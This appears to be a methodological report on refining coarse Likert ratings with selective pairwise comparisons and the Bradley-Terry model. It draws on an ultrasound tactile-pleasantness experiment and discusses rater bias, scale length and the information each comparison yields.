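# Refining Likert ratings with selective pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

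## Ratings, pairwise comparisons and the method that combines them

Rating with selective pairwise comparison is a method for scoring items on a quality that no instrument measures, such as the pleasantness of a touch or the visible quality of a compressed image. People first rate every item on a short scale, then compare only pairs of items with similar ratings. If two ratings are far apart, the researcher records a win for the higher-rated item without asking anyone to compare the pair. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of wins and losses, turns all of these outcomes into one fine-grained score per item.

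*Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (Satake, Nagano and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in this form to find out which of 15 touches people liked best. Ratings and pairwise comparisons are both much older.

### Ratings and comparisons

In this report, a Likert rating is one person's judgment of one item on a short ordered scale, for example from −3 (unpleasant) to +3 (pleasant). Many researchers use the name, which comes from the psychologist Rensis Likert, in this loose sense. In the strict sense, according to *Differential Item Functioning Analysis of Likert Scales*, a Likert scale is a questionnaire that offers three to nine ordered responses to each of several statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher adds up a person's responses.

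Ratings need only one judgment per item, and a reader can see at once what a +3 is supposed to mean. But they are coarse, and fifteen items cannot all receive different ratings on a seven-point scale. Even a rater who spreads them as evenly as possible, with two items on six of the levels and three on the seventh, leaves nine pairs tied. People also use the same numbers differently. Tsukida and Gupta (2011) point out in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* that a 3 from one person may not mean what a 3 means from another, that it is hard to say how bad something must be to deserve a 1, and that a rater who encounters something better than the top mark has no higher rating to give it.

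In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two items and picks the one that is, for example, more pleasant, sharper or better written. They don't have to decide what a number on a scale means. Most studies forbid ties or count a tie as half a win for each item. The experiments are simple to run, as *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes, but the analysis is harder.

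Any two ratings can be turned into a comparison by checking which is larger. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether comparisons made this way are as accurate as those people make directly. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 participants in each. Some participants, chosen at random, gave a number for each question, such as the age of a person in a photograph or the distance between two cities. The others saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. Shah and colleagues then converted each pair of consecutive numerical answers into a comparison and counted the mistakes in both sets of comparisons.

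| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, numbers turned into comparisons | Median time, comparison | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
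| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparison did better in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one. The size of the advantage may not carry over to Likert ratings, though, because guessing the distance between two cities is very different from choosing one of seven levels of pleasantness. In the two tasks most like a Likert rating, the taglines and the search results, the gap was only 2 and 5 percentage points. Those tasks have no true answer, so "error" there means disagreement among participants. Each comparison also yields only one bit of information, so a study needs many of them.

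*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant because it kept the judges and the items fixed and changed only the form of the question. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings in each. They judged five aspects, including brush technique and composition, once by rating from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. There were 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that agreement was still higher for the comparisons when they equalized the counts.

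The ratings were still needed, because a person who prefers one painting to another may think both are poor. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to order the paintings, and tied that order to the 1–5 scale with the ratings on which the experts agreed.

### The number of pairs

Each of n items can be paired with n − 1 others. Adding these up counts every pair twice, so n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Fifteen items make 105 pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 100 make 4,950.

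Comparisons are quicker than ratings, but not by enough to offset that growth. Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, timed people judging paintings and found that a comparison took 10.71 seconds on average and a direct rating 27.28 seconds. They had only five participants, so the figures are rough. At those speeds, one person would rate 15 paintings in about 7 minutes and compare all 105 pairs in about 19. For 100 paintings, the ratings would take about 45 minutes and the comparisons almost 15 hours. Even with expert judges and only 50 paintings per category, Zhao and colleagues compared only 612 of the 1,225 pairs.

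Much of that labor would also be wasted. If someone has rated one touch +3 and another −3, a direct comparison will very probably agree with the ratings, so the researcher learns little from it. Selective comparison instead uses the judgments on pairs such as two touches both rated +1, whose order the ratings don't show.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A record of wins and losses is not yet a scale. Human judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, and no ranking agrees with all three outcomes. They also change their minds about the same pair. The Bradley-Terry model accommodates this by treating each outcome as partly a matter of chance. Every item i has a strength πᵢ, a positive number, and

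P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

An item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Most work uses the logarithm of the strength instead, θᵢ = log πᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by πᵢ then gives the same formula in another form:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The number θᵢ is item i's Bradley-Terry score. If one item scores 1 point above another, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the higher-scoring item wins with probability 1/1.37, or about 0.73. This is equivalent to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a lead of 2 points gives a probability of 0.88 and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5.

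Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every θ changes none of the probabilities. Neither does multiplying every π by the same constant, which is why Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe the strengths as unique only up to such a constant. A researcher has to fix the zero by convention, for example by making the scores average zero. Tsukida and Gupta compare this with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit put the zero in different places and neither choice is wrong. A score of 0 therefore does not mean "neutral", and a score of 1.5 from one group of items cannot be compared with a 1.5 from an unrelated group. Stretching the scale, for example by doubling every score, keeps the items in the same order but changes what the numbers mean, so a lead of 1 point no longer corresponds to a probability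 of 0.73.

*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) fits the Bradley-Terry model to 372 comparisons from a taste test of four versions of one product. The fitted strengths for versions 1 to 4, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%, and the model gives 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108), or 83%. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the model can still estimate a 62% chance that version 3 would win, because tasters compared both with versions 1 and 2.

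These indirect estimates depend on the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Real preferences may not follow this rule. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it didn't, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges may have responded to that characteristic whenever it appeared in a pair.

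### From Thurstone to Satake

Building a scale from comparisons goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), in which the psychologist Thurstone used the inconsistency of people's judgments to measure distances on the scale. Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will sometimes change their preference. Thurstone supposed that each specimen evokes a response that varies between occasions, following a normal distribution around a typical value, and that the person prefers the specimen that evokes the stronger response at the time. The share of comparisons each specimen wins then indicates the distance between the two typical values, with a more lopsided split meaning a greater distance.

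The Bradley-Terry model keeps this picture but replaces the normal curve with the slightly different logistic curve, which makes the formula simpler. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the late 1920s for ranking chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Bradley came to the subject from sensory testing, where a taster's palate tires quickly and judging two samples at a time is easier than judging many. The model has since been used in fields including animal behavior, wine tasting and the development of large language models.

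Pooling judgments can hide disagreement between judges, as in one of the examples that Bradley and Terry gave in 1952. Two tasters compared pork roasts from hogs on three different diets, and each diet appeared in ten of each taster's comparisons. One taster chose diet 1 once and diets 2 and 3 seven times each. The other chose diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. Their combined totals of 8, 12 and 10 look like near indifference, although the tasters had opposite opinions of diet 1.

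*A paired comparison approach for the analysis of sets of Likert-scale responses* (Dittrich, Francis and colleagues, 2007) converts Likert responses that people have already given into paired comparisons. Francis, in *Modelling the latent class structure of multiple Likert items*, explains the conversion with a survey in which people rated six environmental dangers from 0 to 4. A respondent who gives water pollution a 4 and car exhaust a 2 counts as finding water pollution more dangerous by two steps. Equal ratings count as a tie. Because the analysis uses only the order and spacing of each person's answers, it matters less whether that person tends toward the extreme categories or avoids them. The method requires the same response scale for every item and treats the steps between neighboring categories as equal.

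This kind of conversion cannot separate two dangers that a respondent rates 4, even if the respondent would have clearly ranked one above the other if asked. Satake and colleagues, who cite Dittrich and colleagues, go one step further by showing participants the close pairs again. Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues (2026) have since taken much the same approach in *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*, where viewers rate images first and then compare only those in the same quality category.

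### The four steps

The method runs as follows.

1. Rate. Each person gives every item a Likert rating, the pre-rating.
2. Compare. For each pair the researcher works out the rating gap, which is the difference between that person's two pre-ratings. The person then compares the pairs with a small gap directly.
3. Fill in. For every other pair the researcher records a win for the item with the higher pre-rating, although nobody has compared the two.
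4. Fit. The Bradley-Terry model turns the direct and the filled-in comparisons together into one score per item.

Suppose someone rates touches A and B +2, C +1 and D −1. The researcher has decided that people should compare pairs with equal ratings twice, compare pairs one point apart once, and skip the rest. The person therefore makes four judgments, two of A against B and one of C against each of them. The three skipped pairs all involve D and go into the data as losses for D.

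The direct comparisons can now overturn part of the original order. If C beats both A and B, each result is an upset, meaning a win for the item with the lower pre-rating, and C may finish on top. D is never compared directly with another touch, so if its rating is wrong, the data still contain three losses that no one observed. These losses also cause a problem in the last step, because an item that never wins has no finite score unless the researcher adds something to the fit.

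### The ultrasound experiment

Satake and colleagues studied what makes a stroke on the forearm pleasant. They produced the strokes without touching the skin, by focusing ultrasound on a point in the air so that the pressure there is strong enough to feel. Four arrays of small ultrasound emitters hung about 400 mm above a desk. The participant laid the left forearm underneath, and a spot of pressure about 10 mm wide moved 150 mm along it, from near the elbow toward the wrist. A depth camera measured the shape of the arm so that the focus stayed on the skin.

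The spot came in five patterns. One applied steady pressure, one pulsed 200 times a second, and two swung from side to side as they moved, one in long waves and the other in short ones. The fifth used two weaker spots, 5 mm apart, meant to feel like a single broad touch. Each pattern was presented at 50, 100 and 300 mm per second, for 15 stimuli in total, and each presentation lasted three seconds. Six men and four women aged 20 to 29 took part, wearing headphones that played white noise.

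The rating stage began with a tournament. Participants first felt all 15 touches. The experimenters then divided the touches at random into five groups of three, and participants chose the most and least pleasant touch in each group. Each participant then chose the most pleasant of the five winners and the least pleasant of the five losers. These two touches became the fixed ends of that participant's scale, +3 and −3, against which they rated the other 13. The tournament gave participants an example of both ends of the scale before they started rating, as a precaution against some rating biases. It also means that +3 represents the touch a participant found most pleasant of the 15, not a particular amount of pleasure.

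In the second stage participants compared pairs with the same pre-rating twice and pairs one point apart once, each time picking the more pleasant touch. The averages per participant were these:

| Rating gap | Treatment | Pairs | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | compared twice | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| 1 | compared once | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 2 or more | filled in | 64.2 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 105 | 53.9 |

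Participants each made between 45 and 66 comparisons, and the whole session took about 30 minutes. Comparing every pair once would have taken 105 judgments, so Satake and colleagues describe the saving as about half. That figure leaves out the rating stage. If every step presented each touch once, a participant felt about 53 touches before the comparisons began and another 108 during them, for a total of about 161. A full set of comparisons after the same first run through the touches would have needed 225. The saving in presentations is therefore a little under 30%, although the shorter design also has participants judge the closest pairs twice.

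Satake and colleagues fitted the model to each participant's outcomes separately by maximum likelihood, choosing the strengths that make the recorded outcomes most probable. They then rescaled each participant's results so that the lowest became −3 and the highest +3, to match the range of the pre-ratings. The rescaling makes before-and-after plots easy to read, but a difference of 1 point no longer corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. The chance now differs between participants, because someone with mild preferences and someone with strong ones both end up with scores from −3 to +3.

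### What the experiment found

Every participant's final scores correlated with their pre-ratings at more than 0.8, and most scores changed by 0.5 to 1 point. The comparisons also separated tied ratings, as intended. Participant F had rated the pulsing touch −3 at all three speeds, and after the comparisons the three had distinct scores. The order of F's scores for the double-spot touches at 100 and 300 mm per second also reversed. Satake and colleagues suggest that the comparison forced a clear decision where the rating had been vague.

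On the question about touch, the average result differed from individual preferences, much as with the two tasters of pork. Averaged over all ten people, none of the new patterns was more pleasant than steady pressure, which earlier studies had used. But six of the ten preferred a new pattern: two liked the double spot best, three the long side-to-side waves and one the short waves. Of the other four, three preferred steady pressure and one the pulsing touch. Fitting one set of scores to everybody's outcomes would have hidden these differences.

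The high correlations between the pre-ratings and the final scores are weaker evidence for the method than they look. Satake and colleagues read them as a sign that the comparisons preserved each person's general preferences, but the pre-ratings decided 61% of the pairs, so a good part of the correlation was there before anyone compared anything. If a participant spread 15 touches evenly over the seven ratings and then tossed a coin in place of every direct comparison, the wins filled in from the pre-ratings would still favor the touches with high ratings. The number of wins per touch would on average correlate with the pre-ratings at more than 0.9. A correlation above 0.8 is therefore not evidence that participants made the comparisons carefully rather than at random.

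The changes of half a point to a point do not show that the scores improved, because coin tosses would also separate tied touches and reverse the order of some neighbors. Participants compared each pair one point apart only once, so a reversal such as F's may reflect a firmer judgment or a passing mood. To tell the two apart, Satake and colleagues would have needed something to check the scores against, such as a full set of 105 comparisons from the same people, which they did not collect. They acknowledge that some omitted pairs might have come out the opposite way and that preferences may drift during a session, and they write that someone should verify whether so few comparisons are enough to detect fine differences.

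The paper also contradicts itself about which pairs to skip. An early passage describes comparing touches within two points of each other and omitting those more than three levels apart, which leaves a gap of exactly three unassigned. The description of the experiment gives the rule in the table above. In the discussion, participants skip gaps of two or more in one place and compare gaps of up to two points once in another. The reported counts point to the rule in the table. Fifteen touches spread evenly over seven levels make 28 pairs one point apart and 52 pairs one or two points apart. Participants compared 27.7 pairs once, which is close to the first figure.

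## Collecting the coarse ratings and limiting their biases

If a bias in the pre-ratings reverses the order of two items, it can add a false win to the data, and nobody will check that win if the rating gap is large enough. A bias that changes only the size of the gaps does less damage. It makes people compare pairs whose order was already clear, or skip pairs worth comparing.

### Differences between raters

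*Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018) analyzed ratings from 25 women who each judged the attractiveness of 80 photographed faces twice, on a scale from 1 to 8. A separate group had rated the same faces beforehand. For every extra point in that group's average, one woman's ratings rose by 2.21 points and another's by 0.55. Part of this difference reflects taste, since the ratings of someone who disagrees with the group will follow its average less closely. But the women also spread their ratings of the same faces differently, and the regression figures imply that the widest spread was about 2.6 times the narrowest.

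One reason is that people imagine different ends for the scale. Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) point out in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* that one person gives the top mark to the most attractive face in the set, while another saves it for an imagined face better than any of them. Many people also avoid the extremes.

The researcher should choose pairs and fill in outcomes from one person's ratings at a time, because some people rate more harshly than others. A strict person who rates everything one point lower than a lenient person still produces the same order and the same gaps, unless ratings pile up at the bottom of the scale. But if the lenient person rates A +1 and the strict person rates the better item B −1, comparing their ratings would wrongly give B a loss.

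Treating each rater's ratings separately does not correct for raters who stretch or squeeze the scale. Two people may feel the same difference between two touches, but one rates them 0 and +1 and the other −1 and +1. Under the rule Satake and colleagues used, the first person compares the pair and the second skips it. People who squeeze their ratings together therefore make more comparisons, while people who stretch them have more outcomes filled in without a comparison.

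### Whether miscalibrated ratings hold more than their order

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, dispute the view, held by many researchers, that only the order of a rater's scores is usable if nobody knows how the rater turns opinions into numbers. They imagine two reviewers who each score one of two items, assigned at random. A reviewer always gives a better item a higher score but may otherwise follow any rule. Neither reviewer has ranked anything, so someone who uses only rankings has to guess which item is better. Picking the item with the higher score is not reliably better than guessing, because if one reviewer always scores higher than the other, the pick depends only on who got which item.

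Wang and Shah's solution is to pick the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the difference d between the two scores, for example

P(pick the higher-scored item) = ½ × (1 + d / (1 + d)).

Suppose two items have true values of 0.8 and 0.2, and one reviewer reports them accurately while the other adds 1. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, it scores 1.2 against 0.8 for the better item, and the rule picks the better item with a probability of only 0.36. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2, and the probability is 0.81. The average over the two assignments is 0.58. Wang and Shah proved that the rule does better than guessing for any two reviewers of this kind, because whenever one assignment puts the scores in the wrong order, the other puts them in the correct order and further apart. They also extended the result to rankings of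 many items.

The gain is small. In their simulation with one overgenerous reviewer, the rule lowered the error rate from 50% to about 46%. When both reviewers were accurate, the rule still erred about 38% of the time, although trusting the higher score would have made no errors.

Coarse ratings look much worse in the model from *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025). The model assumes that everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, but each person can only rate an item 1 or 0 and has a private threshold for giving a 1. A person's ratings separate two items only if that threshold falls between them, and the researcher has to question each new person to find it. Villemaud and colleagues proved that a near-perfect ranking of n items requires on the order of n² people, whereas ranking by comparison requires on the order of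 n log n judgments.

The error of a ranking is the total number of places by which its items differ from their correct ranks. With n items and m people, where m is much larger than n, the largest error that the ratings still allow is on average about 2n²/m, provided that thresholds and items are spread in the same way. For 50 items and 2,500 people this is 2, the error from swapping two neighbors. Sorting 50 items by pairwise comparison takes roughly 50 × log₂ 50, or about 280 judgments. Scales with more thresholds need proportionally fewer people. A seven-level scale has six thresholds, so it would need a little over 400 people instead of 2,500.

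The two results are compatible because Wang and Shah's reviewers never give two different items the same score. As Villemaud and colleagues point out, that is possible on a continuous scale but not when 15 items share seven levels. Villemaud and colleagues' model only applies where people rank the items in the same order, which the participants in the ultrasound experiment did not. If one of those participants rated two touches +1, no number of other people's thresholds can show which touch that participant prefers, so the researcher has to ask again.

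Large rating gaps are safer than small ones only because ratings are noisy, not because of either of these results. If raters made no errors, a gap of one point would be as trustworthy as a gap of five. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) had 50 people rate the beauty of 75 images twice, using a slider from 1 to 7. The difference between someone's two ratings of an image had a standard deviation of 0.91. If the errors are independent, the gap between someone's ratings of two different images contains the same amount of noise, so a gap of 1 is about as large as the noise and a gap of 2 about twice as large.

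### Drift and the preceding item

Besides this random noise, ratings can shift systematically during a session. In another experiment, Pombo and colleagues asked people to rate how squashed 75 ellipses looked, in three rounds. Although everyone saw examples of a 1, a 4 and a 7 before starting, the 35 participants who passed a comprehension check gave ratings about 0.2 points lower in the second and third rounds than in the first. On a scale of whole numbers, a shift of 0.2 would move roughly one rating in five down a level. If the shift happens partway through a single round, later items get lower ratings than equally good earlier ones, which can reverse the order of close items. Beauty ratings of varied images did not drift in the same design.

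The preceding item has a larger effect. Huang and colleagues found that each rating moved toward the rating before it and away from the actual attractiveness of the face before it. The standardized effects were 0.21 and −0.11 for faces, and 0.17 and −0.09 for the pleasantness of ringtones. When the preceding faces were equally attractive, a face received about 0.21 points more for every additional point in the preceding rating, so the same face would get about one point more after a 7 than after a 2. That is enough to turn a tie into a gap of one point, or a gap of one into a gap of two, in which case the participant never compares the two faces.

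For the ellipses, Pombo and colleagues found almost the same pull toward the previous rating, 0.22 points per point. They found none for the beauty images, which showed animals, objects, people and scenes, and suspect the effect depends on how similar the items are. Studies that need fine-grained scores usually involve similar items, such as 15 strokes along the same forearm, so researchers should expect this pull.

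Changing the response format does not eliminate the pull toward the previous rating. In *Love at second sight*, 16 students judged faces as simply attractive or not, and they still judged a face more favorably after an attractive one. *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition* reports the effect for unfamiliar faces rated on a continuous bar with no numbers. When Huang and colleagues had participants speak their ratings instead of pressing keys, the pull fell from 0.21 to 0.16, a difference just short of statistical significance. When participants also alternated between faces and ringtones, it fell to 0.07 for the faces. Alternating lengthens the session, though, because it requires a second set of items to rate.

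### Crowded levels

Raters sometimes put nearly everything at the top of the scale. *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training* (Routh, Paramasivam and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier survey in which students rated the importance of 62 characteristics on a seven-point scale. Every theme came out as "important" or "very important". Selective comparison saves no judgments on ratings like these. If a student used only the top two levels, with 31 characteristics on each, no pair would have a gap of 2. Comparing ties twice and the rest once would take 2,821 judgments, although 62 items make only 1,891 pairs. Routh and colleagues dropped ratings for their own survey of 91 characteristics and gave each respondent 50 random comparisons.

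They also warn that people who tire of a long list may start giving the same answer every time. Burton and colleagues had to exclude a few participants who pressed only one key. In the ultrasound design, someone who rated all 15 items the same would face 210 comparisons, so it is worth checking the ratings before the second stage.

Ratings can also cluster at both ends of the scale. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) studied peer reviewers' and language models' questions about scientific papers. In a pilot, expert annotators rated the questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, more than 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5, and Sharma and colleagues replaced the scale with yes-or-no judgments.

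If a participant rated seven of 15 items at the bottom of the scale and eight at the top, they would compare each of the 49 tied pairs twice, making 98 judgments. The researcher would fill in the other 56 pairs as wins for the upper group. Because no direct comparison would connect the two groups, the researcher could not tell from the data how far apart they are. The split may be correct, since some qualities are close to being either present or absent, and a fine-grained score adds little for such qualities.

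Items that differ but share a level are a lesser problem, because the second stage exists to separate them. Rounding can give the same rating to two items almost a full level apart and different ratings to two nearly identical items near a boundary. This is a reason to compare items at neighboring levels as well as tied ones.

### The length of the scale

Researchers disagree about how many levels a rating scale should have. Sung and Wu (2018), in *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)*, cite one researcher who argues that more levels make ratings more reliable and valid, and another who recommends five or six because they are easier to handle and lose little reliability. In selective comparison, the number of levels also determines how many comparisons remain. The table assumes 15 items spread as evenly as possible, two comparisons for each pair on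 the same level and one for each pair on neighboring levels.

| Levels | Same-level pairs | Adjacent pairs | Filled-in pairs | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 28 | 68 | 46 |
| 5 | 15 | 36 | 54 | 66 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 110 |

Using three levels defeats the purpose of selective comparison, since comparing every pair once takes only 105 judgments. Real ratings are spread less evenly across the levels than assumed in the table, so participants in the study by Satake and colleagues averaged 53.9 comparisons on seven levels instead of 46.

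Nine levels would reduce the number of comparisons to between 32 and 37, but each step would represent a smaller difference. If the nine levels cover the same range as seven, a gap of two steps shrinks to 1.5 points on the seven-level scale. That is about 1.6 times the noise that Pombo and colleagues measured, compared with 2.2 times on seven levels and 3.3 times on five. The researcher would save about ten comparisons but fill in more pairs in the wrong order. Seven levels are a reasonable compromise for 15 items but not enough for a long list, because 100 items would still need more than 2,500 judgments.

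### Remedies and their costs

Showing people all the items before they rate any gives them an idea of the range. Burton and colleagues showed 30 faces for 0.3 seconds each, or nine seconds in all. For long texts, a preview could double the reading. Burton and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how well such precautions work, since nobody can separate a response bias from a person's true impression.

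Anchoring the ends of the scale with each participant's own best and worst items, as in the ultrasound experiment, does more to discourage participants from crowding everything into the top levels or saving the top mark for something imaginary. In that experiment, selecting the anchors took 25 extra presentations per person. If one item is far worse than the rest, fixing it at −3 may also cause the other 14 to bunch together near the top, which increases the number of comparisons again.

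Another option is to rate against a fixed reference, for instance by presenting the same item before every rating and calling it 0. This could counter drift, because people no longer have to remember what a 0 is like, but it roughly doubles the number of presentations. The reference probably has to be repeated to help much, since the examples that Pombo and colleagues showed once, at the start, did not prevent drift.

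Randomizing the order of items takes almost no effort, but it helps averages more than individual ratings. Across many people, the effects of preceding items tend to cancel out. They remain within one person's ratings, which this method uses to select and fill in pairs. A fixed order is worse because everyone then makes similar errors. It also makes ratings look more reliable than they are. When people rated the ellipses again, the standard deviation of the differences between their two ratings was 0.92 in the same order and 1.03 in a new order. Anyone who collects repeated ratings should reshuffle the items each time.

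Averaging two ratings of each item reduces random noise by about 30%. People might repeat their first rating from memory, but Pombo and colleagues estimate that this has little effect in sets of nine or more items. Without this effect, their figure of 0.91 would have been about 1.00.

The main drawback of a second round of ratings is the time it takes. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared the two methods on computer-generated gestures and found that a rating took 31 seconds on average and a comparison 25. Rating 15 items again would therefore take nearly eight minutes, as long as 19 comparisons. At the speeds that Bethi and colleagues measured for paintings, it would take as long as 38 comparisons. Extra comparisons are a better use of that time if the close pairs matter most, but a second round of ratings does more to prevent errors in the pairs that nobody will compare.

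### Lines and best-worst choices

A visual analogue scale replaces the levels with a continuous line on which people mark a position, but the extra precision may not be real. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used several formats to collect ten judgments of how positive or negative each of 100 product reviews was. Agreement between annotators, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 for both a seven-level scale and a slider, and 0.64 for a blank line that annotators clicked on. The correlations with the reviews' star ratings were almost identical, between 0.877 and 0.881. If two ratings of the same image typically differ by most of a point, much of the detail below one point is noise. A line also removes most ties, so the researcher has to decide how close two marks must be before a person compares the items.

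Sung and Wu propose putting several items on the same line. People drag each item into place and adjust until the relative positions look right, and no two items may occupy the same point. This single task yields both ratings and an order. It suits sentences or pictures that stay on the screen better than touches and sounds, which are gone before the next one arrives.

In best-worst scaling, people see a small group of items and pick the best and the worst. Burton and colleagues showed people 30 faces in 30 groups of five, with each face appearing in five groups. A face's score was the number of times a person picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst. Other participants rated the same faces from 1 to 9. Everyone repeated the task at least three days later. For distinctiveness, the correlation between a person's first and second sets of scores averaged 0.66 for best-worst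 scaling and 0.53 for ratings. For trustworthiness, with a different set of faces, the averages were 0.76 and 0.63.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ratings, because participants rated each face once but considered it five times in the best-worst task. Two ratings per face in each session could have raised 0.53 to as much as 0.69, and 0.63 to 0.77, by the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a participant's mood that day would affect both ratings.

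An advantage of best-worst scaling as a first stage is that its outcomes are judged directly, not inferred. Picking the best and worst of five items settles seven of the ten pairs among them. However, Han and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. They also developed a version that repeatedly divides items into upper, middle and lower groups, producing 27 ordered groups after three rounds, but found it too expensive for large sets.

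Best-worst scores are also purely relative, so a person who trusts everyone and a person who trusts no one can produce identical scores. Burton and colleagues suggest adding a question that fixes a point on the scale, such as how trustworthy someone would have to look before the participant would lend them money.

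## Choosing which pairs to compare directly

A direct comparison is most useful when its outcome is hardest to predict. The researcher therefore needs a way to estimate how useful each comparison would be, and a rule for choosing pairs when the number of comparisons is limited.

### Information in one comparison

Suppose the Bradley-Terry scores of two items differ by d, and the higher-scoring item wins with probability p. Let y be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The derivative of the outcome's log-probability with respect to d is y − p. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, which equals p(1 − p) for a single comparison. Information from independent comparisons adds, so after k comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1/√(k × p(1 − p)).

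| Score difference | Chance that the higher item wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 89 |

One comparison of two equal items gives as much information as five or six comparisons of items 3 points apart. But comparing items 1 point apart gives only a fifth less information than comparing equal items, so the pairs don't need to be perfectly matched.

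Careless answers make distant pairs even less useful. If a person presses the wrong key in one comparison in ten, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.16 for equal items and from 0.045 to 0.011 for items 3 points apart. An unexpected result in a distant pair is then more likely to be a slip than a sign that the scores are wrong.

To use these figures, the researcher must already know the scores roughly. Before the comparisons, though, the researcher has only ratings, and a rating level has no fixed value in Bradley-Terry points. A pilot can give a rough estimate of that value. If 27% of the direct comparisons between neighboring levels are upsets, one level is worth about 1 point. If only 5% are upsets, it is worth about 3 points, and comparing neighboring levels yields little information.

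The figures also assume that the model holds for close pairs, so that even a slight difference makes the better item more likely to win. If people cannot perceive differences below some threshold, they guess, and their choices contain no information about which item is better.

Finally, the table describes the difference within the compared pair, and close pairs are less efficient for measuring longer distances. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a researcher wants to measure the distance from A to C. Twenty-four direct comparisons of A with C give a standard error of 0.63. Splitting them between A with B and B with C gives 0.92 because the errors of the two steps add up, although these comparisons also locate B. A study that needs accurate distances as well as an order should therefore include some pairs that are moderately far apart.

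### Rules based on the ratings

The rule that needs the fewest comparisons is to compare only items with the same pre-rating, because their ratings don't determine their order. Mahmoudpour and colleagues use this rule for light fields, which are scenes recorded from many viewpoints and shown as short videos. Viewers need much longer to judge these than ordinary images, so comparing every pair would take too long.

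This rule can never correct an order error between levels in one person's data. Suppose someone mistakenly rates A one level above B, where B's level contains b items and k more items sit below it. If every pair counts once, the Bradley-Terry model orders items by their number of wins. A has at least k + b filled-in wins, even if it loses every comparison on its own level. B has at most k + b − 1 wins, even if it wins every comparison on its level, so A finishes above B whatever the person answers.

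Such errors are probably common. With the noise that Pombo and colleagues measured in beauty ratings, a one-point gap would have the wrong sign about 14% of the time, assuming that the errors are normally distributed and all true differences are equally likely beforehand. Fifteen items spread evenly over seven levels form 28 pairs on neighboring levels, so about four of those pairs would stay in the wrong order. Mahmoudpour and colleagues select pairs separately for each viewer, so pooling people's data helps, because two items that one viewer puts on different levels may be tied for another, who then compares them.

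Also comparing items at neighboring levels, as Satake and colleagues did, lets a person correct these errors, but it roughly doubled the number of comparisons in their experiment, from 26 to 54 per person. They compared tied pairs twice and neighboring pairs once. The table above doesn't justify this difference, because the two kinds of pair are worth almost the same if a level is about 1 point. A better justification is that the ratings already favor one order for neighboring items and neither order for tied ones.

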